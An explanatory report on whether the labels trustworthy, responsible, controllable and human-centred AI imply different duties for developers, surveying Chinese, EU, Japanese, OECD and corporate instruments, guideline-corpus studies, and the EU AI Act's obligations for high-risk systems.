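# Do trustworthy, responsible, controllable and human-centred AI differ in practice?

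## What are the four labels, and where did they come from?

Trustworthy AI, responsible AI, controllable AI and human-centred AI are labels that governments, companies and standards bodies give to the kind of artificial intelligence they want developers to build. The label appears in the title or opening lines of a document, followed by a list of demands. This report calls any such document an "instrument", whether it is a statement of principles, a company policy, a technical standard or a law.

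In everyday English the four adjectives mean different things. Trustworthiness is a quality of the thing someone relies on. Responsibility belongs to people and firms, who can answer for what they did. Controllability concerns whether an operator can steer or stop a machine, and "human-centred" (also "human-centric" or "people-centred") concerns whose interests a design serves. Each label might therefore imply a different list of tasks for a developer. But officials often put two or three of them into one sentence, sometimes without defining any, so the choice of adjective may not change the developer's work at all.

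### Where each label came from

The earliest of the four official uses is Chinese. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns research, industry and national strength, but in a passage on risks such as lost jobs and privacy violations, the State Council promises to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". This wording comes from DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), a translation by a group of China specialists. Xi Jinping used similar wording in April 2025, when he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", according to the state-media summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central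 Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi also asked for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, which is a separate demand for self-reliance. Some translations use "secure" instead of "safe" because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

Responsible AI is mostly a corporate term, and Microsoft is among its best-known users. In 2018 Microsoft set out six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In June 2022 it published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that turns those principles into requirements for its product teams. Microsoft had earlier used "trustworthy" instead, naming its big 2002 security programme Trustworthy Computing.

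"Trustworthy AI" reached European policy through the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018. The group received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. The group developed this definition into seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. The guidelines are not binding, as the think tank cep points out in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*. Their purpose was partly commercial and diplomatic, since the EU hoped to become a global leader in "trustworthy AI".

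The Japanese company Fujitsu used the human-centric label before Japan's government did, releasing a product called Human Centric AI Zinrai in 2015. A government review council developed the government's version over eight meetings in 2018. Maruyama studied the minutes of those meetings using quantitative text analysis in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*. A higher government council adopted the outcome in 2019, in March according to Ichikawa (2025).

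That outcome, Japan's Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, is closer to a plan for a country than to an engineering text. It starts from three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Seven principles follow:

1. human-centricity
2. education and literacy
3. privacy protection
4. security
5. fair competition
6. fairness, accountability and transparency
7. innovation

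"Human-centric" is both in the title of the Japanese document and the name of one of its seven principles. Under that principle, AI must not infringe basic rights, people must decide for themselves how to use it, and society should keep them from becoming over-dependent on it. The council wrote the seven principles mainly for legislators and public administrators. One of the few passages specifically about developers says they should learn business models, social science and ethics as well as the technology. A short closing passage asks developers and businesses to draw up their own principles and comply with them, but the document gives them no specification to follow.

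The people behind these documents were reading one another's work, so some overlap in content is to be expected. The Japanese council cites the EU group's December 2018 draft in a footnote, for its definition of AI. Fujitsu wrote its March 2019 ethics commitment with AI4People, a European forum.

### Documents that carry several labels

The clearest mixture comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. In May 2019 its members adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It has five principles for everyone involved in AI:

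- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

All five principles come under the heading "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". Here "responsible" describes how people look after AI, while "trustworthy" describes the AI itself. The governments also call for "a human-centric approach to trustworthy AI" in the preamble, and under the second principle they ask developers to respect "human-centred values". A month later the G20 (2019), the group of the largest economies, adopted the principles and kept both labels from the heading. By the time of OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the 2024 update, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles.

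In the May 2024 update, ministers added that mechanisms should be in place for people to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. A reader would expect to find this duty under "controllable", but the ministers put it under "trustworthy". They also rewrote the heading of the second principle, which in 2019 was "Human-centred values and fairness", and moved "human-centred" into the text below it. The title over the five principles stayed the same, even though the duties under it had changed.

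The EU put two of the labels into law. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and part of its purpose, as stated in the European Commission's *Article 1*, is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines 68 terms, but neither label is among them, so neither has a legal definition. Companies' obligations come instead from the Act's bans on certain practices, its requirements for high-risk systems (those in listed uses such as hiring or credit scoring), and its rules on transparency and on general-purpose models.

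The second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* defines both trustworthy AI and human-centric AI. Six experts compiled the joint glossary under the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, a forum for aligning EU and US policy. Its definition of trustworthy AI combines the EU group's three parts (lawful, ethical, robust) with a list of characteristics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as being valid, secure, explainable and fair. It defines human-centric AI as an approach to design and use that "prioritizes enhancing human capabilities rather than replacing them".

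On paper, those are different demands. A company could build a lawful, accurate and secure system solely to replace its call-centre staff, and that system would fit the glossary's trustworthy entry much better than its human-centric one. But the experts included human rights and democratic values in both entries, and one of their three sources for "human-centric" is the EU group's guidelines for *trustworthy* AI.

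Chinese officials also mix the labels. In a July address in Shanghai, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), Xi asks countries to take "a people-centered approach", wants AI to be "secure and controllable", and calls for it to be "a trusted tool for humanity". He also uses "responsible", but to describe China ("a responsible major country") and not the technology. China's AI Plus policy, a programme for spreading AI through the economy, includes a people-centred approach and "safe controllability" a sentence apart in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy*. However, the same label can mean quite different things in different translated documents. The phrase "people-centric development thinking", which was already in the 2017 plan, is a slogan about raising living standards and has little to do with how an engineer designs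 a screen or a warning.

### Who can make a developer comply

All this mixing would matter less if the documents had equal force, and they do not. Four kinds of instrument carry the labels.

Principles have the least legal force. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment, and the OECD expects the governments that sign up to do their best to follow it. It is not legally binding, so no authority can fine a developer for ignoring it. Japan's council wanted the international discussion of developers' principles to stay in "a non-regulatory, non-binding framework". Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* observes that most regulators have preferred this approach, and the EU's choice of binding rules was the exception.

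A company policy can be enforced more strongly than principles, but only inside the company. Managers can hold back a product that fails the policy or discipline a team that skipped a step, but they can also rewrite the policy at short notice. Outsiders can enforce it only indirectly, if a customer has written it into a contract or a consumer-protection agency decides that the company's public promises were misleading.

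A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure that a standards body publishes for any organisation to use. Following one is normally voluntary, but some customers insist on it, and for some standards auditors can grant, refuse or withdraw a certificate. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of EU law. A company may comply another way, but then it has to show that its method meets the legal requirements.

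Law is the only one of the four that public authorities can enforce directly. Enforcement of the AI Act falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, the same sort of office that polices unsafe toys and appliances, and, for general-purpose models, to the European Commission through its AI Office. Their possible measures include withdrawal, which keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall, which brings a system back from its users or disables it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but a duty can be law for years before anyone can enforce it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lawmakers amended the Act this year, it applies only in part so far, and it will take full effect in 2028.

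EU law also assigns duties according to two roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a hospital uses it to recruit nurses, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that builds the program for its own use is both.

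The roles can also shift. Under certain conditions, distributors and importers may count as the provider, for example if they put their own brand on somebody else's high-risk system, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 84* explains. Outside EU law, the roles are often less clearly separated. The OECD uses the term "AI actors" for everyone who plays an active part in a system's life, and leaves it to each of them to act "according to their respective roles". A developer cannot tell from the OECD text alone which of its demands apply to developers and which to their customers.

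### When a label makes a practical difference

A label makes a practical difference if a developer who switches to it from another label must do, document or prove something new. "Do" covers changes to the system or to how people build it, such as adding a stop function or testing for bias. "Document" covers written records, such as an impact assessment, which is a pre-release analysis of whom the system may affect and how. "Prove" means satisfying an auditor or an authority that the work is adequate. A developer who has already tested for bias under one label has no new duty if the next label requires the same test.

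The test can mislead if the label and the kind of instrument change together. Suppose the maker of the hiring program has been following Japan's human-centric principles and now wants to sell in Europe. It will face a great deal of new work, but the different label may not be the reason, because the kind of instrument has changed too. A fair comparison changes only one of them. For example, it could compare human-centric principles with trustworthy principles, or trustworthy guidelines with a law that also has "trustworthy" in its first article.

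The first of three competing answers is that the labels mark different duties. Controllable AI needs a working means of stopping the system, responsible AI needs a person or an office that answers for it, and meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee the other. The second answer is that the labels rename the same duties. On this view, every author asks for safety, fairness, transparency and oversight, and the adjective depends on who is writing and for which audience. The OECD's mixed vocabulary fits this second view fairly well, but the glossary's separate entries fit it less well.

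The remaining answer is that duties depend on the type of document, whatever its label. If that is right, a developer should ignore the label and ask whether the document is a set of principles, a company policy, a standard or a law, and who can enforce it. The EU's use of "trustworthy" gives this answer some initial appeal, because the word described a set of voluntary guidelines in 2019 and part of the purpose of a binding regulation five years later.

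## Do guidelines and research papers put different content behind the labels?

If the four labels are different names for the same work, documents with different labels should contain much the same guidance for developers. Researchers have been comparing AI documents in bulk since about 2018, often starting from a guideline corpus, which is a coded collection of AI principles documents. To code the documents, researchers read each one, assign its passages to categories such as privacy or fairness, and count how many documents have passages in each category.

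### What the large collections found

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents on AI ethics, a corpus that later reviewers often use. Of these, 88% were published after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18, and most of the others came from universities, international bodies, non-profits and professional associations. The researchers sorted the documents' demands into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility also in 60, and privacy in 47. They saw the documents converging globally on these five. But no principle appeared in all 84 documents, and only six documents mentioned solidarity.

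*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) examines a smaller sample of 21 guidelines that had proved relevant in international debate. It leaves out most national documents and most company policies, but includes a few prominent ones, such as the EU expert group's guidelines, the Beijing AI Principles and the short lists from Google and Microsoft. An issue counted only if a document gave it at least one paragraph, except in documents so short that they consisted of brief mentions. Privacy, accountability and fairness each counted in 17 of the 21 guidelines. Human oversight, control or auditing, the category closest to "controllable", counted in 12. Hagendorff also found that the most frequent issues are those for which engineers already have technical fixes or could develop them, so some of the agreement may reflect what engineers know how to do.

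Later researchers got similar results from other samples. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 47 principles from 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Corrêa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 guidelines and found 17 recurring principles, the most common of which resemble those in the earlier studies. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, summarise both studies and eight other reviews.

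Papademas and colleagues then compared the most common principles across the ten reviews with the EU group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Every EU requirement had a counterpart. This is fairly good evidence that the labels are different names for the same duties, because the reviews cover documents with many different labels, while the EU list has only one. However, "responsibility" or "professional responsibility" is among the most frequent principles in the reviews but not among the EU's seven requirements, which include accountability instead.

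The corpora are dated. Three of the four came out before the EU published its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, at a time when most of the available documents were voluntary. The results are also not fully independent, because Jobin's and Hagendorff's samples both include the Montréal Declaration, the OpenAI Charter and the EU group's guidelines.

Reviewers also borrow one another's categories. Laine and colleagues, in one of the ten reviews, grouped the ethical terms in 93 articles on AI auditing under eight principles. For completeness, they added sustainability, dignity and solidarity, which none of the articles explicitly mentioned. This gave them the same eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found. Attard-Frost and colleagues chose their four principles before reading the documents. Some of the agreement between reviews therefore comes from the reviewers' choice of categories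 rather than from the documents.

### Why shared principles do not make the labels synonyms

All these researchers coded documents by principle rather than by label, so they could tell how many documents mention fairness, but not whether "responsible" documents treat it differently from "trustworthy" ones.

Sorting the best-known corpus by label would not help much either. Of the titles that Jobin and colleagues list, six contain "responsible", one contains "trustworthy", and none contains "human-centred" or "controllable". The list has no document from a Chinese issuer, although "controllable" is mainly a Chinese official term, and it doesn't include Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. Most of the documents have titles about ethics, or plain ones such as "AI Principles". The well-known convergence was therefore found mostly among documents with none of the four labels in their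 titles.

The categories are also very broad. Jobin and colleagues put responsibility, accountability, liability and acting with integrity into one category and counted 60 documents under it, even though those documents take different positions. Some name developers as the accountable party, while others name designers, "institutions" or "industry". Some propose settling liability in advance, for instance by contract, while others concentrate on remedies after something has gone wrong. The documents also differ on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

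Suppose two documents apply to the maker of a program that ranks job applicants. Under the first, the firm should test the program for bias, and under the second, it should let rejected applicants appeal. Jobin and colleagues would code both under justice and fairness. Testing for bias requires data scientists, test data and a measure of bias. Handling appeals requires staff who can reopen a case and overrule the ranking, so the firm could complete either task without having started the other.

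Some of this variation is linked to the type of organisation that wrote the document. On transparency, Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while private companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A regulator and a company can therefore both call for transparency but ask a developer to do different work, regardless of which label their documents use.

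Counting the issues each guideline covers also hides differences in depth. In Hagendorff's sample, Microsoft's list has 75 words and one edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE, has 108,092, yet each gets the same mark for an issue it covers. Hagendorff found that almost all the guidelines suggest technical solutions exist for many of the problems they describe, but only two contain any real technical explanation.

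Jobin and colleagues found that the documents converged on principles, but they also reported "substantive divergence" in how the principles are interpreted, why they are considered important, whom and what they apply to, and how they should be implemented. Differences in application and implementation matter most to a developer. The corpora make it hard to argue that each label has its own separate set of values, but they leave open whether each has its own set of tasks.

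### Labels inside other labels

The coding schemes also suggest that one label may be part of another, so that their duties are neither identical nor wholly separate. Three of the eight themes in Fjeld and colleagues' scheme are human control of technology, professional responsibility and promotion of human values. These sound a lot like controllable, responsible and human-centred AI, but in this scheme they are themes within one general set of AI principles.

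Documents differ even more in where they place trust. The EU group made it the overarching term, in the title of its guidelines. Jobin and colleagues treated it as one of eleven principles and found it in 28 documents, one of which warned against trusting AI too much. Corrêa and colleagues grouped trustworthiness with reliability, safety and security.

ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, also treats controllability as part of trustworthiness. It covers technical systems in general, and its other dimensions of trustworthiness include accuracy, resilience, security, transparency and usability. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences against the specification. Transparency came up in 21 of the papers and accountability in 12, but controllability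 in only five.

The specification defines individual properties much more exactly than most writers define the labels. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) reproduces three of its definitions. An item is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A system is robust if it maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances. It is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. An engineer who knows the conditions and the time interval can test a system against definitions like these.

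If controllability is part of trustworthiness, and both documents mean the same thing by control, then "controllable" would be the narrower label. A developer who meets every requirement on the trustworthy list has also dealt with control, but making a system controllable still leaves privacy, fairness and the other requirements to address.

### The newer text analyses

More recent studies use collections that contain much more law. The main one is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It holds laws, bills, executive orders, standards and other documents that deal directly with AI. More than half of them come from the US Congress, according to *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), and the great majority date from the last few years.

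A project at MIT scored more than 1,000 AGORA documents from 1 to 3 on how fully each covers 24 kinds of AI risk and 14 sectors of the economy. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description. The scores improve on a yes-or-no label because a document that merely mentions a risk scores lower than one that describes it in detail. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) builds on these scores.

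In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), researchers trained a model on 91 policies, also drawing on 24 interviews, and used it to classify 883 AGORA documents by policy attribute. They checked a sample of the results by hand against AGORA's own subject tags. They left out foreign governments and private companies because they were studying the US public sector.

That choice excludes most of the interesting cases for comparing the labels, including China's "controllable", Japan's "human-centric" and Microsoft's "responsible". The MIT project sorts documents by risk and sector, regardless of the adjective in the title. AGORA also includes bills that Congress has not passed, so its document count does not measure how many duties anyone has to perform.

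Still, this kind of collection could help with the third answer, that duties depend on the type of document. Jobin and colleagues had few binding texts to compare with voluntary ones. AGORA has both, so a researcher could compare how a law and a voluntary standard treat the same risk.

### What a direct test would look like

To test fairly whether the labels make a difference, a researcher would have to choose documents of the same type by their label. For example, they could compare company policies from the same few years, some headed "responsible" and others "trustworthy". The researcher would black out those adjectives so that they could not influence the people coding the documents.

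The coders would then record duties instead of principles, noting who must do what, what record they must keep and who checks it. For example, an entry might read "the product team tests error rates for each group before release and a review board signs off the result" rather than just "fairness". At least two people would need to code each document separately, because these judgements vary. When three members of Mehrotra's team independently coded a quarter of their papers, their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.91 after about two months of discussion.

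The comparison has to cover policies with the same label as well as policies with different labels, because two responsible-AI policies may differ as much as a responsible-AI policy and a trustworthy-AI policy do. A developer can learn something from the label only if duties differ more between labels than within them. A simple extra check would be to black out the labels and ask someone to guess them from the duties. If they do no better than chance, the labels probably have little content of their own.

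Matching documents might be hard to find, because companies seem to favour "responsible" and public bodies "trustworthy". To study "controllable", the researcher would also need translators or coders who read Chinese.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen, 2024) comes closer to such a test than the guideline corpora do. In December 2021, Göllner and colleagues searched four databases for papers from the previous two years and kept 254 of the 10,313 results. They collected the definitions of responsible, trustworthy, ethical and human-centred AI in those papers and drew a Venn diagram of the terms in them. Eight terms, or 24% of the total, appear under all four labels: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency.

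The human-centred set comes from a single source, and a term can't appear in all four sets unless that source uses it. A few more definitions of human-centred AI might well have raised the overlap above 24%, which looks low for labels that are supposed to mean the same thing.

The search biases the figure in the other direction. Göllner and colleagues searched only for papers that mention privacy together with ethics, explanation or trust, so unsurprisingly privacy, ethics and explainability turn up under every label. They also found that many terms appear only in definitions of trustworthy AI, but they point out that most of the terms came from such definitions. Because the samples are so uneven, the 24% figure is weak evidence either way.

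Their study also compares definitions in research papers, which don't impose duties. Two researchers can both define their kind of AI as "fair" but have completely different procedures in mind. The diagram does not include "controllable".

### How researchers actually use the words

Göllner and colleagues' account of how the terms are used is better supported. They report that researchers often use "responsible AI" interchangeably with "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI", and they treat "human-centred AI" as a similar expression. Only five of the 254 papers explicitly set out what makes AI responsible, but this count calls for some caution because "responsible" was not one of their search terms. Still, Jobin and colleagues had found the same pattern in guidelines two years earlier. Many documents referred to responsible AI, but few defined responsibility or accountability.

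Because the term "responsible AI" is used loosely, the size of its literature depends on how articles are counted. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, gathered 17,799 articles by searching AI journals and conferences for words such as "fair", "bias", "privacy", "security" and "reliable". Only 380 of them, about 2%, use the term "responsible AI". Many of the researchers who wrote the rest presumably don't think of their field as responsible AI. A computer scientist who works on protecting private data counts as a responsible-AI researcher under this search, but could equally well count as a trustworthy-AI researcher in another survey.

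Probasco and colleagues at CSET examined whether researchers and policymakers mean the same things by the terms for the properties that supposedly make AI trustworthy. They named the problem of mismatched meanings after Inigo Montoya, who tells another character in *The Princess Bride* that a word he keeps using does not mean what he thinks it means.

The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords. Twelve came from the description of trustworthy AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the researchers added "trust". They dropped "valid" and "accurate" because nearly everyone in AI research wants valid and accurate results. About 14% of the papers contained at least one keyword. The researchers then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most-cited papers of 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all.

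For most keywords, most of the papers matched NIST's meaning, with some quite large exceptions. Only about half of the "safety" papers concerned the safety of AI. The rest used AI to make something else safer, for example by detecting whether workers are wearing helmets. "Security" split in a similar way, and in one paper on monitoring crops it meant food security. Nearly two-thirds of the abstracts that mentioned "bias" used it in a technical sense, for assumptions or adjustable numbers that a model needs to learn. The rest dealt with racial or gender bias, or with ways of reducing bias.

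A policymaker who saw a rising number of papers on AI and bias might conclude that researchers were working on discrimination, when many of them were describing ordinary features of their models. Most of the papers discussed accountability as a concept or argued that it is important, without proposing a way to achieve it in a particular case. If "responsible AI" is mainly about accountability, the papers in this sample contained less engineering work on its central demand than on any other.

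The keyword study can't show whether papers on responsible AI differ from papers on trustworthy AI, because none of its 13 keywords is one of the four labels. The 50 most-cited papers are also not a random sample, and nobody on the team read the full texts for this purpose. The search was in English only, which excluded nearly everything in the Chinese database that CSET had available.

Governments that use the same label also disagree about what it means. In a separate comparison of national guidance on trustworthy AI, CSET found six terms common to Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. But the five countries define these terms differently, disagreeing, for instance, on what counts as a fair system and who is accountable when AI causes an accident. CSET thinks the differences are large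 enough to affect whether countries can share technology and make their systems work together. The US Departments of Energy and Defense also have ethics frameworks that don't match well.

The label alone is therefore not a reliable guide to a developer's duties. A firm that meets the British idea of trustworthy AI may have to do more to meet the Canadian one. Comparisons between labels also call for caution, because some of the variation would exist whatever labels were used.

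### Keep the labels apart, or drop some of them?

Several authors have tried to clear up the confusion by defining the terms. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (Hogenhout, 2021) is a discussion paper from the UN's technology office and does not necessarily express the UN's official views. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) is written for engineers who turn a client's wishes into written requirements. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Digital Trust Council, argues for independent certification.

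Their definitions, together with those of Göllner and Zhang, are not easy to combine:

| Source | Responsible AI | Trustworthy AI | Human-centred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogenhout | takes account of societal values and of moral and ethical considerations | people can trust it to act in a lawful, ethical and robust way | keeps human values central to development, deployment, use and monitoring |
| Göllner and colleagues | the umbrella term, which covers ethics, explanation, privacy, security and trust | an outcome of responsible AI | the manner in which to build responsible AI |
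| Zhang and colleagues | a system of techniques and people that acts on human values and makes practitioners accountable | safety, security, fairness and privacy, with institutions, software and hardware to support them | – |
| Villamizar and colleagues | accountability and governance through the system's life | the umbrella term, in the EU group's sense: lawful, ethical and robust | usability, inclusiveness and fit with human needs |
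| Papakonstantinou and colleagues | a matter of internal process | a matter of real-world outcomes that outsiders can verify | – |

Göllner and colleagues treat trustworthy AI as part of responsible AI. Villamizar and colleagues instead treat responsible and human-centred AI as dimensions of trustworthy AI, or as ways of achieving it. Hogenhout's entries for responsible and human-centred AI are so similar that it's hard to think of a system that would satisfy one and fail the other. Controllable AI has no column because it isn't among the terms these authors compare.

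Papakonstantinou and colleagues draw the sharpest distinction in their paper on certification. They admit that people often use "responsible" and "trustworthy" interchangeably, but they think this hides a gap, which they illustrate with buying a car. Knowing that the manufacturer followed good safety procedures gives a buyer a reason to trust the car, but a sensible buyer relies on safety standards, tests, and a certificate that the manufacturer gets only if the car passes, rather than on the dealer's word. After the sale, people also track what happens on the road.

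On this view, a firm that wants to be responsible assesses risks, sets up review procedures and tests its models. A firm that wants its AI to be trustworthy must also let an outside body verify how the system affects people once it is in use. In high-stakes settings, Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want evidence that the system does some good, not only that it avoids harm. If everyone adopted this distinction, it would change what developers have to do and prove.

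Following a procedure is different from getting a good result, but "responsible" and "trustworthy" are not established names for the two. The paper says its understanding broadly agrees with NIST's framework and the EU group's guidelines. However, the EU group followed its guidelines in 2020 with checklists that a company can fill in about itself, so it includes internal process under "trustworthy". The distinction also suits the people who drew it, because if trustworthiness requires independent verification by definition, the definition itself creates a need for what the Digital Trust Council recommends.

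Villamizar and colleagues make the more moderate claim that ethical, responsible and human-centred AI "differ subtly in focus". A team that starts from "responsible" might first ask who approves a release, while one that starts from "human-centred" might first ask whether users can operate the interface. This difference seems plausible and could affect which tasks get done when time is short.

The difference matters less in their own example, though. A team is building a platform to screen job applications. It lists concerns such as fairness, explainability and human oversight, and turns them into written requirements. For example, the model must explain every decision in plain language, and a legal expert must validate the project documents. The team never has to decide whether the explanation belongs to responsible or human-centred AI, because the requirement is the same either way. The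 subtle differences in focus may help the team remember what to ask, but they have no further use.

Nasr-Azadani and Chatelain (2024), in *The Journey to Trustworthy AI*, would drop the terms "responsible AI" and "ethical AI". They regard AI as a tool, like mathematics, and argue that "Responsible Mathematics" would puzzle anyone and that only people and companies can be responsible. In their example, a carmaker announces a "responsible self-driving car". Its engineers would have to ask what that means and whether it is a legal or an ethical demand, and they could start work only when someone replaced "responsible" with a more specific word, such as "safe".

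They also worry that a company might train a model purely for performance and treat responsibility as an extra added afterwards, expanding or shrinking the team in charge of it as the law becomes stricter or looser. They call this "Responsibility-as-a-Service".

The advice to use specific words is good, because an engineer can't test whether a hiring program is "responsible" but can test whether its error rates differ between men and women. The argument about mathematics is weaker. "Responsible AI" is often shorthand for responsible *development* of AI, and nobody who uses it that way thinks the software will take the blame. The OECD uses the word in this sense when it writes of "responsible stewardship". Dropping "responsible" could also remove a reminder that some duties fall on people and can't be met by changing the code.

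Nasr-Azadani and Chatelain keep "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term, although they concede that it has no concrete definition. They compared the attributes that NIST, UNESCO, the IEEE and the OECD associate with the term and found lists of different lengths and contents, which they put down to the four bodies' different missions. They propose that each organisation choose the attributes that matter in its case and turn them into benchmarks or tests, which leaves "trustworthy" as little more than a label for the attributes chosen.

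In a 2021 UN paper, Hogenhout calls trustworthy, responsible, human-centred and similar terms "brand names", which matter much less than the principles behind them. Organisations may pick any of these names or make up their own, and Hogenhout mentions "Mindful AI" as an example of a made-up one. Hogenhout's scheme merges principles from about a dozen frameworks into six groups. Control appears there as a group called governance, with human agency and oversight as its only entry.

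The comparison with brands is useful and fits the evidence that researchers use the labels interchangeably. But the choice of label is unimportant only if the principles behind it mean the same thing from one document to the next, and often they don't. Jobin and colleagues found that the disclosures required for "transparency" included the source code, the use of data, the system's limitations and the amount of money someone had invested in AI.

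## What does trustworthy AI require of a developer?

A list of principles won't tell a developer what to build if "transparency" alone can mean four different disclosures. The EU has gone furthest in turning the label "trustworthy AI" into tasks, moving from guidelines to a law and now to a series of draft technical standards with "trustworthiness" in the title. The label stays the same across these documents, so it can't explain any change in the developer's work, but the type of document (guidelines, law or standard) might.

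### From seven requirements to a checklist

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines have seven requirements, which the group considered equally important:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system and can intervene.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, withstands errors and attacks, and has a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data and controls the quality of data and access to it.
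4. Transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developer avoids unfair bias, makes the system accessible and consults the people it affects.
6. Societal and environmental wellbeing: the developer considers energy use and the effects on work, society and democracy.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people can report harm and obtain redress.

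In July 2020 the group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which turns each requirement into questions for the team building a system. Under human oversight, the team considers whether it has a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. The transparency questions include whether the team adequately logs the system's decisions or recommendations, and the wellbeing questions include whether the system could harm the environment.

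ALTAI is much closer to engineering than the guidelines are, but it is still a self-assessment. Nobody outside the company has to see the answers, and a team can release its product even if it answers "no" to the logging question. Teams that do keep a log still have to work out for themselves which decisions to record, how long to keep the log, and who may read it.

### What the AI Act made binding

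The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, repeat all seven requirements and describe them as non-binding. The binding duties are in the articles, and most of them apply only to high-risk systems. Some of the seven requirements survived almost whole, while one nearly disappeared:

| 2019 requirement | Main duties for high-risk systems | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | design for human oversight (Article 14) | yes |
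| Technical robustness and safety | risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | yes |
| Privacy and data governance | data quality (Article 10) | yes, though privacy duties come mainly from data protection law |
| Transparency | technical documentation (Article 11), logging (Article 12), instructions for deployers (Article 13) | yes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | checks for bias in data (Article 10); accessibility (Article 16) | partly; diverse design teams and stakeholder participation are voluntary |
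| Societal and environmental wellbeing | almost none | largely voluntary |
| Accountability | quality management (Article 17), conformity assessment (Article 43), monitoring after sale (Article 72) | yes |

For wellbeing, Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover energy-efficient programming and other ways to limit environmental harm. But providers of general-purpose models must document energy consumption, and providers of high-risk systems must report serious harm to the environment as an incident. A company can still sell a high-risk system without reducing the system's electricity use or considering whether it will put people out of work.

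The firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants has much more to do under the other six headings. Before release, it must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce those risks and test the program against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The firm must also use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It also needs technical documentation for the authorities, automatic logging, and instructions that state the program's accuracy and limitations for customers such as hospitals.

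The firm must do all this within a quality management system, a documented set of roles, procedures and reviews. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database. After the sale, it must collect data on how the system performs in use. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner if someone has died.

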